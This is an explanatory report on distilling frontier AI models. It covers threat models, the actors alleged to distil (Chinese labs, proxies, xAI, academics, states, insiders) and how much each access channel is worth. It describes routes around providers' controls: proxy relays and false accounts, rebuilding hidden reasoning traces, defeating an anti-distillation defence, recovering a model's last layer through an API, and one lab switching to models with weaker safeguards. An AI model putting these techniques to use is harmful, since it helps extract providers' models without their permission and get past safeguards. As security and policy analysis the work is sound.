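# Who can distil a frontier AI model, with what access, and at what cost

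## What is distillation, and what must a threat model of it specify?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their large models, but rivals can use it too. Anyone who can send requests to a model and keep the replies can collect training data for their own model without needing the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Distillation is therefore different from weight theft, which means copying those numbers without permission.

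A language model works on tokens, units of text about four characters long in English. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. Distilling such a model takes three steps:

1. The distiller, meaning the person or organisation that wants the student, collects prompts: coding problems, exam questions, customer requests.
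2. The distiller sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the reply. With a commercial model this goes through an API, the interface by which a customer's software sends requests to a model.
3. The distiller trains the student to predict the stored replies, token by token. The student is rarely a blank network. Most distillers start from a base model, one that already has general training.

*DistillGuard* (2026) lists Stanford Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM among the early projects of this kind. All three are small open models that gained substantial capabilities from the outputs of proprietary ones. The method has changed little since. In *SODA* (2026), the teacher is OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which is reachable only through its API, and the students are Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The paper compares a newer method with the standard baseline of simply training the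 students on the teacher's replies.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

Write x for the prompt and y for the teacher's reply, a string of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The student gives each token of the reply a probability p, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

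The teacher's next token adds 1.39 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if the student gives it 0.5. Lowering the loss therefore means giving more probability to the tokens the teacher wrote.

The original form of distillation asks for more than text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Their argument was that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information too. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the classifier generalises. With q for the teacher's probabilities and a running over every token in the vocabulary, the language-model version of the loss is

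$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{a} q(a \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Hinton and his co-authors also divided the raw scores of both networks by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so that very small probabilities have a noticeable effect on training.

They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another distillation run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected one bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

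Suppose a teacher, at some point in a reply about Python, gives "list" a probability of 0.5, "tuple" 0.3 and "set" 0.2. Soft targets give the distiller all three probabilities at once. A text reply shows only the word chosen at that point, so the distiller would have to send the same prompt many times to estimate the probabilities.

Distillers of closed models usually have to train on the teacher's text, which is called "hard" distillation. Matching the teacher's probabilities instead requires its full distribution and a tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens) that both models share, and the strongest closed models usually provide neither, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out in its work on web agents.

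*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) shows that hiding a teacher's word probabilities is not, by itself, enough to prevent distillation. The paper compared machine translation students trained on the teacher's outputs with students trained to match its word probabilities. A single output held, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German–English, yet students trained on such outputs did better than the others on English–German and about as well on Thai–English. These were small networks on one narrow task, so the result does not settle how well the method works on frontier models.

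### Answers, reasoning traces and grades

A distiller can put a teacher to three uses, and each leaves a different kind of record in the teacher's logs.

The simplest method is to collect the model's answers, such as a solved problem, a translated page or a working function. An answer can also be a new task for training the distiller's own model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that some distillers wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose.

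Stored answers only show what the teacher did from its own starting points, so a student that goes wrong halfway through a proof has no example of how to continue from there, and its errors can compound. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from imitation learning for this. If a learner errs at a small rate ε on the expert's examples, its worst-case total error over a task of T steps grows in proportion to εT², so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the error.

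Reasoning traces are the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. Training a student on them doesn't change the loss function, since a trace is just more text to predict, but it gives the student an example of how to break the problem down. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes such traces as an especially rich training signal. Providers commonly hide or summarise them for this reason, among others, so distillers look for substitutes. According to Anthropic, accounts it traced to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. A trace obtained this way may not match the steps that led to the answer, but it can still be useful for training.

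The teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several attempts at a problem, the teacher scores each one, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning with the teacher supplying the reward. It addresses the weakness of stored answers because the feedback concerns the student's own attempts, including the bad ones. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this feature to distinguish the method from ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's replies. Anthropic reports rubric-based grading among the tasks it attributes to DeepSeek.

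A teacher's grade for a student's attempt may be a single number, so a distiller can learn from the teacher while collecting almost none of its prose. But the student's attempts change as it improves, so the distiller has to ask the teacher to grade each new batch. Some distillers avoid these repeated requests by training a separate model to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, then rewarding the student when that model can't tell them apart.

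### When distillation is unauthorised

Frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions for customers, as Anthropic says in the post that accuses others of illicit distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, also describes using distillation to adapt models to specialised fields such as the life sciences. It counts distillation as authorised when it happens within a company or when an open model's licence permits it. An in-house team can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations, which an outsider with an API account cannot obtain.

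Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's provider has forbidden it. The provider may prohibit training on the model's outputs in its terms of use, or it may bar the user from access altogether. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching both its terms of service and its regional restrictions, under which it offers no commercial access to Claude in China.

Unauthorised distillation therefore differs from authorised distillation in permission, not technique. The training code may be identical, and single requests often look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection hard. It prefers the term "adversarial distillation" and writes of "malicious actors", but a company can break a provider's terms without meaning harm. The term "unauthorised" leaves motive open. The law may also change. Just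 Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against entities responsible for such extraction.

### The five entries of a threat model

A threat model is a written statement of which attackers are a concern, what they want and what they can do. Without one, claims that a model "can be distilled" or that a defence "works" have no definite meaning.

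Libon and colleagues show that how well a defence works can depend on the distiller it is tested against. The defence they studied alters the teacher's choice of words so that its replies train a student badly. Its inventors had tested it against a distiller who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues let the distiller delete repetitive passages, which needs no further access to the teacher, and send twice as many requests for the same set of prompts. At the three mildest of the five settings they tested, the student recovered almost all of the accuracy that the defence had removed.

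A usable threat model of distillation needs five entries:

- The distiller: who they are, what skills and base model they already have, and what they stand to lose if the provider identifies them.
- The goal: which capability they want, and how closely the student has to resemble the teacher.
- The access: what they can send to the teacher and what comes back. Libon and colleagues call this the interface profile.
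- The budget: how many requests they can make in total (the query budget), how many different prompts they have (the data budget), and how much money and computing power they can spend on training.
- The test of success: what they measure, on which tasks, and what result would count as enough.

Libon and colleagues' framework covers access, requests and prompts, and treats all computation on the distiller's side as free. This assumption is reasonable for testing a defence, since the provider can't control what happens on the distiller's machines. It is less suitable for asking who could afford to distil a frontier model, because training costs money and some distillers have little.

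### Accuracy and fidelity

The goal is the part of a threat model that people most often leave vague, and older work on "model extraction" helps to specify it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied the small prediction models that Amazon and BigML then hosted for customers. They listed three motives for copying one: to avoid paying for each query, to learn about the private data behind the model, and to evade it when it is used as a spam or malware filter.

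They wanted near-perfect copies from as few queries as possible, and they succeeded for simple models. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown parameters. The services returned precise confidence values, each of which gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to recover the model. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds. When the service returned only the predicted label, the attacks that still worked needed up to 100 times as many.

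This sort of algebra is harder to apply to large neural networks. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) recovered weights directly, but only for networks with a single hidden layer and only when they had the raw scores in 64-bit precision. For larger networks they trained a copy on the teacher's outputs, which is distillation, and this led them to separate two goals.

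Accuracy is the share of cases in which the student gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share in which it gives the same answer as the teacher, right or wrong. If a teacher answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a student that answers all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%. A student that repeats all the teacher's answers, including the ten mistakes, has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%.

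Which of the two matters depends on the distiller's goal. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the distiller wants a good model to use, from reconnaissance, where the distiller wants a stand-in for rehearsing attacks on the original. Only reconnaissance benefits from copying the teacher's mistakes, because a flaw found in the copy is then more likely to exist in the original too.

Accuracy is enough for a distiller who wants a useful product, and it is much easier to achieve than exact agreement with the original. In one experiment on photographs of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier every advantage, including the original's training images and settings. The copies still agreed with the original on only about 93% of test images, and on about 67% of images altered to cause errors. Part of the gap comes from randomness in training, which no number of queries can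 remove. The experiment used a small classifier, not a language model, but it gives good reason to doubt any claim that a distiller has exactly copied a frontier model.

### An invented case: a start-up and its coding assistant

Suppose a ten-person company wants to sell an assistant that fixes bugs in Python code and runs on the customer's own machines. All figures below are made up.

The distiller is the company itself. It has an open-weight base model, one whose weights anyone may download, and two engineers who can fine-tune it. The company pays for its API account under its own name, so a ban or a lawsuit would harm it.

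The company wants accuracy on one narrow job, and doesn't need fidelity to the teacher or the teacher's knowledge of history or law. This makes distillation considerably easier. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that a distiller seeking one capability can concentrate its requests there, whereas copying general ability takes prompts from many fields, and typically many more of them.

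The attacker has the same access as any paying customer. It sends text and gets text back, with no token probabilities and at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

The company bases its budget on 20,000 past bugs that it has the right to use, each with a test that shows whether a repair works. It asks the teacher for two repairs per bug, which takes 40,000 requests and, at 1,500 tokens per exchange, 60 million tokens. It then runs the tests, discards the repairs that fail and trains the student on the rest. This filtering needs no further requests and keeps some of the teacher's errors from reaching the student.

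The company tests the student on a further 500 bugs that are not in the training data. Before training, the base model repairs 150 of them, and the teacher repairs 350. The company decides beforehand that a student that repairs 250 would be good enough to sell. Counting working repairs is a better test than checking whether the student's replies read like the teacher's because, as Song and Zheng warn, a student can closely imitate a teacher's style and still lack its competence. The company should also compare the result with its next-best option, which may be a stronger open-weight model that needs no distillation.

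Whether the project is authorised depends on the provider's terms or the model's licence, not on these figures. If the provider's terms forbid customers to train competing products on its model's replies, the company is an unauthorised distiller, even though it pays its bills and hides nothing. The same work would be authorised if the company took its 40,000 repairs from an open-weight teacher with a permissive licence, and it could then also read the teacher's token probabilities.

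## Who would distil a frontier model, and what does each want?

Besides the start-up in the invented case, a graduate student, a spy or a company with its own data centres could train a model on the same replies. The table gives the main parts of a threat model for each kind of distiller. Its last column describes the public evidence, since some rows are based on named cases and others only on reasoning about motive and opportunity.

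| Distiller | Goal | Computing power and base model | Access | Cost of detection | Success | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory barred from the service | Catch up in reasoning, coding and long tasks | Large; its own base model | Proxies, false accounts, purchased logs | Low so far: lost accounts, threats of sanctions | A next release close to the best on the market | Allegations by a targeted company and US agencies; Beijing rejects them |
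| Rival with lawful access | Catch up, or check its own model | Large; its own base model | Customer account in its own name | Lost account, lawsuit | A better product, sooner | One admission in court, without figures |
| Small firm, academic or hobbyist | One narrow skill, or a research result | Small or rented; an open-weight model | Customer account, public datasets | High for a firm, low for a hobbyist | Good enough for the job, or for publication | Published papers and datasets |
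| Malicious user | One dangerous capability that no provider can monitor | Usually small; an open-weight model | Stolen or anonymous accounts, proxies | High: prosecution | Works on the one task, however weak elsewhere | Inferred |
| State | Military, intelligence or economic strength | Very large, or borrowed from companies | Through companies, proxies or spies | Sanctions, diplomatic damage | Less dependence on foreign models | Use of the resulting models documented; awareness "likely"; direction not shown |
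| Insider at the provider | Money, a new job, a cause | Little; a buyer supplies it | Internal outputs that customers never see | Very high: dismissal, prosecution | Getting valuable data out unnoticed | Inferred |

### Rival laboratories barred from the service

Most of the public detail about barred laboratories comes from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The US government's main account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), is an advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, its signals-intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies. It names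 StepFun and five of the companies on Anthropic's list. The agencies may well have drawn on the same providers' records, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent sources.

All eight companies develop their own models. They already have base models, training staff and a good deal of computing power, and can feed a teacher's replies into their existing training process. According to Anthropic, they mostly want Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with software tools. Some also want help with engineering. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build the practice environments in which Alibaba trains its models. That breaks the same access rules but isn't distillation, so heavy traffic from a barred company does not by itself show how much training data the company collected.

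Such a laboratory's success depends on how it compares with its competitors, which keep improving. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Detection has done these companies little harm so far, partly because they had no lawful accounts to lose. When Anthropic banned a pool of accounts it had traced to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, the policy researchers Wildeford and Bearman argue that the companies went ahead because they expected to lose little compared with the value of the data. They recommend sanctions, which would hurt a company like Alibaba more because it does so much business outside China. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese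 examples*.

This class has the most evidence behind it, but some of that evidence needs careful reading. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year, so the claim can be true only of later versions of the DeepSeek models.

### Suppliers of access and of logs

A laboratory that Anthropic refuses to serve can still get Claude's replies from other suppliers. Some run proxy services, known in the Chinese market as "transfer stations", which resell access by passing customers' requests through large numbers of accounts. The distiller still chooses every prompt and can ask for grades or written-out reasoning, as a direct customer could.

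Other suppliers sell logs of past exchanges. An app, or a routing service that forwards requests to whichever model the user selects, saves each question and reply and sells copies. Anthropic reports that SenseTime trained on logs from vendors of this sort. The buyer can't choose the prompts or have the teacher grade its student's attempts, but it sends the teacher nothing. The provider sees only the original users, who are often legitimate customers. For this reason, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes the trade in logs as much harder to stop than direct collection.

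According to Anthropic, proxy operators that sell access to Claude often also save their customers' exchanges without telling them, so a programmer who buys cheap access may be producing training data for a company he has never heard of.

Suppliers are missing from the table because they don't need to train anything, so they need no base model or computing cluster. Wildeford and Bearman point out that proxy services earn money on each use, so they benefit from more distillation. They also have no reason to turn away customers who want access for other purposes. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that relied on such resellers to run more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps, with Claude writing the messages. The studio wanted Claude to hold conversations, and nothing in the case suggests that it trained a model.

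For the same reason, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US technology-policy think tank SCSP, cautions that a relay alone does not prove that all its customers are distilling. A relay also doesn't identify the distiller. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in the accounts it tied to Alibaba.

### Rivals with lawful access

American companies distil their competitors' models too. In spring 2026, Elon Musk testified in a California federal court in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology to train its chatbot Grok, he first called this a general practice among AI companies and then conceded that xAI had "partly" done so, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk admits xAI used OpenAI models for Grok training*.

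An admission by the distiller is better evidence than an accusation by the target, but Musk's is vague. "Partly" could mean a few thousand test questions or a large share of Grok's fine-tuning data. Techlusive's *Elon Musk reveals xAI relied on OpenAI models “partly” to train Grok* (2026) also reports that Musk spoke of companies using other AI systems to validate their own, which might only involve comparing answers.

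A US company can open an OpenAI account in its own name, so it doesn't need proxies. Techlusive notes that training on a competitor's model may violate the provider's terms but isn't clearly covered by existing law. xAI's use of OpenAI's models is on the record, but any breach of OpenAI's terms is an inference. A US company has more to lose than one barred from opening an account, because the provider knows who it is, can close its account and can sue it in an American court.

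### American companies and Chinese teachers

Thinking Machines, a US company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, openly used a Chinese model as a teacher for its first model, Inkling. The company said in its announcement that it began post-training (the stage after a model has learned from general data) by fine-tuning Inkling on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) placed this in the final phase of training, while Tom's Hardware wrote of early training data. Both descriptions fit, because this was the first step of post-training, which is the last phase. The company says the step took a small fraction of the computing power and most of the rest went on reinforcement learning.

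That is distillation, but nothing so far suggests it was unauthorised. Moonshot lets anyone download the weights of Kimi K2.5, so Thinking Machines did not need an account that Moonshot could refuse. Only the licence limits what it may do with the outputs.

China has based much of its reply to the US on cases like this. On 27 July 2026 its commerce ministry claimed that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA. The ministry went further on 9 September, the day after the US agencies published their advisory. It said US companies' research reports disclose that they have "extensively distilled" Chinese models, according to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Inkling announcement supports the claim that US companies disclose distilling Chinese models more than it supports the word "extensively".

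According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry's broader complaint is that Washington calls distillation an attack only when Chinese companies do it. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats distillation itself as theft, but a weaker one to a complaint about permission, because Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 for others to build on and Anthropic did not release Claude that way. The ministry also disputes the permissions. According to Global Times, it accuses some US companies of abusing a dominant market position by writing overly broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a provider may choose its customers by country.

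The US agencies' claims also make the question of permission less clear. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot's teacher models include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI itself released with open weights. They also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. If so, and if some of what K2 learned carried over into K2.5, Thinking Machines has learned indirectly from an American model.

### Small firms, academics and hobbyists

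Academics who distil models are easy to identify because they publish their work. *SODA*, for instance, names both its teacher and its students. Academics want findings that other researchers can check, which they couldn't get if they hid the teacher. Publishing doesn't settle whether a provider's terms allow the work, but academics who publish have already accepted the consequences of being detected.

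Like the start-up with its coding assistant, a small firm usually wants one skill and has a business to lose, while a hobbyist risks little more than losing an account.

None of these distillers needs to own a data centre. Thinking Machines lets customers fine-tune Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, through a paid service called Tinker. In the company's demonstration, training the model to avoid the letter "e" took about 27 minutes. That job used no teacher model, but a distiller could upload a file of another model's replies to the same kind of service. A small distiller can now download or rent a large base model, which was once the main advantage of a big laboratory.

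They may not need to query the teacher either, because people post collections of model replies online. One such dataset pairs short programming requests with Kimi K2.5's answers and reasoning, and labels each record with the teacher's name. Once somebody has paid for the requests, anyone can train on the replies. A provider therefore can't count its small distillers by counting suspicious accounts. A hobbyist who shares a dataset also becomes a supplier of logs, usually for free.

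### Malicious users after one capability

A criminal group might want a model that is good at one dangerous thing, such as finding flaws in software, and that no provider can monitor or switch off. The group would not care if the model were poor at everything else.

This class is an inference from motive. In its September report, Anthropic attributes the distillation campaigns to companies that build models. The criminals, spies and spyware vendors elsewhere in the report generally wanted Claude to do work for them. One attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to break into further organisations. While stolen access lasts, using it is much easier than collecting data and training a student model. Instead of distilling a model, a malicious user can also download an open-weight one that a company has already trained, perhaps on a frontier model's outputs.

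The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a campaign to copy a single skill may need few requests, and someone who bought logs would send none.

The nearest documented case involves a company, Zhipu. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu collected frontier models' solutions to hacking exercises before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. It first tried Claude Fable, gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. A company can want this skill for security products, so the case doesn't prove harmful intent. It does show that a distiller seeking a single skill needs a teacher that will answer on that subject, and that even the best model overall is of no use if it refuses.

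### States that direct, tolerate or benefit

A government could direct a distillation campaign, tolerate one, or merely benefit from one, and each claim needs different evidence. If it directed the campaign, there would be orders, funding or tasking. Showing that it tolerated the campaign requires evidence that it knew and decided not to interfere. To show that it benefits, it is enough to find its agencies using models that distillation has improved.

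The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the six companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness". The word "likely" marks even the awareness as a judgement. Awareness is also a much weaker claim than state direction, because a government can be aware of a campaign without ordering it or paying for it. The phrase fits officials who tolerated the campaign, but also officials who knew only its outline.

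China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique and warned of countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to National Law Review. The government might respond this way whether it tolerated the campaigns or believed its companies were innocent.

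One of Anthropic's findings is hard to reconcile with close state control. It alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least part of the exchanges for training. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance footage, including some from cameras outside military facilities. A government running the campaign is unlikely to have wanted that material on an American company's servers. It could still have known about the distillation without knowing that Moonshot was passing on customers' requests.

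There is better evidence that states benefit. SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Wildeford and Bearman cite research on procurement documents in which the Chinese military seeks tools based on DeepSeek, and on Russian developers who adapt Qwen and DeepSeek models for use in Ukraine. The Russian case shows that a state can benefit without any connection to the distiller, because anyone can download the weights. But a state that uses DeepSeek benefits from distillation only as far as it improved DeepSeek, and Wildeford and Bearman concede that the size of this effect is unclear and disputed.

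State institutions also use American models directly. Reviewing 30 days of activity, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts linked to institutions of adversarial states, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says such users routinely get around its controls through relays. These researchers were using Claude as an assistant, so their traffic is evidence that states want access to frontier models, but not evidence about who trains on the replies.

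### Insiders at the provider

An employee might be able to reach outputs that no customer sees, such as unsummarised reasoning traces, token probabilities and stored conversations. An employee with access to the weights might prefer to copy the weights instead. Distillation data would appeal more to an employee who can reach the outputs but not the weights, and who has a buyer with enough computing power to train a model on them.

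The nearest public case to distillation by an insider is a trade secrets suit that did not involve distillation. xAI sued OpenAI over a former xAI engineer, and on 15 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced him to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). AI companies worry about what departing staff take with them, but the case is not evidence that any insider has used one model's outputs to train another. This row of the table is based only on insiders having the opportunity to do so.

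### Companies that fit more than one row

MiniMax is both a barred laboratory and, allegedly, a supplier. Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that the service exists to harvest exchanges for training. The inference is reasonable, but even if Anthropic is right about the ownership and the product list, they don't prove the purpose.

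Moonshot allegedly distilled Claude and is also an acknowledged teacher of Inkling. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed customers' requests to Claude. If they did, they also wanted to present Claude's answers as their own, which requires no training. Zhipu belongs with the barred laboratories in resources and access, but its interest in hacking exercises gives it the same narrow goal as the malicious user.

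The rows therefore describe campaigns better than companies. A laboratory that wants to improve its model broadly can use replies on almost any subject and can continue after losing thousands of accounts. If the same laboratory wants one guarded skill, the teacher model's refusals may hinder it more than lost accounts do.

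## What access does a distiller need?

How far these distillers get depends on what they can send to the teacher, how often, and what comes back. Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich describe this access as a triple (Q, D, P), where Q is the query budget (how many requests), D is the data budget (how many different prompts) and P is the interface profile.

### Requests, prompts and computing power

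Most earlier work on copying language models gave the attacker a single budget and assumed one request per prompt. Libon and colleagues count requests (Q) and prompts (D) separately because different things limit them. Money, usage quotas and the provider's monitoring limit the number of requests. Prompts are limited because someone has to find or write ones that draw out the skill the distiller wants.

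If Q is larger than D, the distiller can send some prompts more than once. The start-up in the invented case has 20,000 bugs and can make 40,000 requests, and its teacher repairs about 70% of bugs at the first attempt. Asking once about every bug would produce about 14,000 working repairs, and asking again about the 6,000 failures would produce roughly 4,200 more, for a total of about 18,200 after 26,000 requests. Asking twice about every bug would cover the same number of bugs and use all 40,000 requests, but it would give the start-up two working repairs to learn from for many bugs. Real results would be somewhat worse, because the teacher is more likely to fail on a bug it has already failed to repair.

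If Q is smaller than D, the distiller has to choose which examples to send. If the start-up had only 5,000 requests, it could first run its own base model on all 20,000 bugs, set aside the 30% or so that the model repairs, and use its requests on the rest.

This sorting takes computing time but no requests. Libon and colleagues count it as free, along with cleaning the replies and training the student, which hides large differences in how much computing power distillers need and can get. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained students of 7 and 8 billion parameters on eight A100 graphics processors, a data-centre chip from 2020. A small firm could rent that many for a short job. A student a hundred times larger needs far more, and so does reinforcement learning, in which the student writes several attempts at each problem throughout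 training. Chinese laboratories also face US export controls on advanced chips, so using computing power for distillation may leave them less for other training.

Computing power can also make up for missing access, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov show for hidden reasoning. A distiller with less computing power therefore gets less out of the same interface.

Q counts a request for a one-word grade and a request for an hour of programming equally, although the programming request costs far more and yields far more training data.

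### What each channel is worth to a student

Every customer gets the model's final text, which is enough to train on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a distiller with only the text loses the teacher's probabilities for each possible token. The training target becomes 1 for the token the teacher produced and 0 for every other token, so the soft-target loss becomes the ordinary loss for training on text.

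Text also mixes the teacher's decisions with its writing style. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* makes this point about models that operate websites, where a decision might be which button to click. A small student trained on a frontier model's text has to learn the phrasing and tone along with the decisions, and the unfamiliar style makes the text harder for it to predict.

Training on final answers can even make a student worse. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a small Qwen model on final answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the Qwen model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. They suspect that its developer had already optimised it for this test, so the drop may not be typical.

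**Reasoning traces** are more useful to a distiller than answers, but commercial providers mostly return only a summary of them. To see how much of the lost value a distiller could recover, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a separate model to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and, if available, the summary. They sent 10,000 questions to their teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 16.4% on MATH500 after training on the teacher's answers and summaries, and 52.4% after training on the rebuilt traces.

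Some of that gain may not come from GPT-5.4 mini, because the trace-writing model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's full traces, which are open to anyone. Another comparison controls for this better, because its trace-writing model learned from a weak version of R1. A Qwen student trained on the rebuilt traces scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, while a student trained on the weak model's own traces scored 19.7%. GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries therefore added something that the weak model could not supply. The rebuilt traces don't have to match the originals to be useful. In some tests they taught the student better than R1's real traces, possibly because real traces contain dead ends.

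**Token probabilities** were what Hinton and his co-authors used, but many closed-model APIs don't expose them, according to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). In *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Han, Wu and Huang tested how much of this information a student needs, distinguishing the token a teacher chooses, the order in which it ranks the candidates, and the exact probability of each. Students from the Qwen3 family wrote their own solutions to mathematics problems, and a larger Qwen3 model ranked the most likely candidates at every token. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, students that learned only the order beat students that matched the probabilities in all six pairings, by 0.3 to 2.9 points.

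A provider that hid the numbers but still returned a ranked list of candidate tokens might therefore protect very little. However, the largest teacher had only 14 billion parameters and came from the same model family as its students. The method also needs the teacher to rank tokens at each point in the student's text, which is easy with an open-weight teacher but rarely possible through a commercial API.

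**Records of tool use** show which file an agent opened, which command it ran and what it did next, with less of the prose surrounding those decisions. A provider cannot hide a call to a tool on the customer's machine, because the customer's software has to carry it out, but it can disguise the material around the call. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which described two such measures. One adds invented tool descriptions to the prompt, and the other summarises what the model writes between tool calls.

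Some APIs let the customer write **the start of the reply**, which the model then continues. Libon and colleagues found that this helps a distiller when the provider deliberately makes its replies less useful for training. Starting every reply with the same single word undid part of the damage. They didn't measure how much it helps when the provider leaves its replies unaltered. DeepSeek offers the feature, but Anthropic dropped it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

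**Fine-tuning access** lets a customer train a private version of the teacher on the provider's servers and use it without receiving its weights. A distiller might use this to get replies in a more convenient form, though the provider would hold a copy of the training file. There is much less evidence on the value of fine-tuning access than on the value of traces or probabilities, and Libon and colleagues do not include it in their examples of input channels.

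### Recovering weights through an API

Access to probabilities once gave researchers more than data for training another model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used it to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's API.

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the internal state g is a list of h numbers and the vocabulary has l tokens, the scores z are

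$$z = W g$$

where W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. In LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, l is 32,000 and h is 8,192. The vocabulary is much larger than the internal state, and the method depends on that gap.

If h were 2, every list of scores the model could produce would be a mixture of the same two lists, however large the vocabulary was. Someone who collected hundreds of lists would find that only two were independent and could conclude that h is 2. The researchers did the same with a real model, collecting more than h lists and counting the independent ones. The calculation also gave them W, but multiplied by an unknown h-by-h table.

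No commercial API returned scores for every token. But OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Researchers could combine these two features to work out the scores of all the other tokens.

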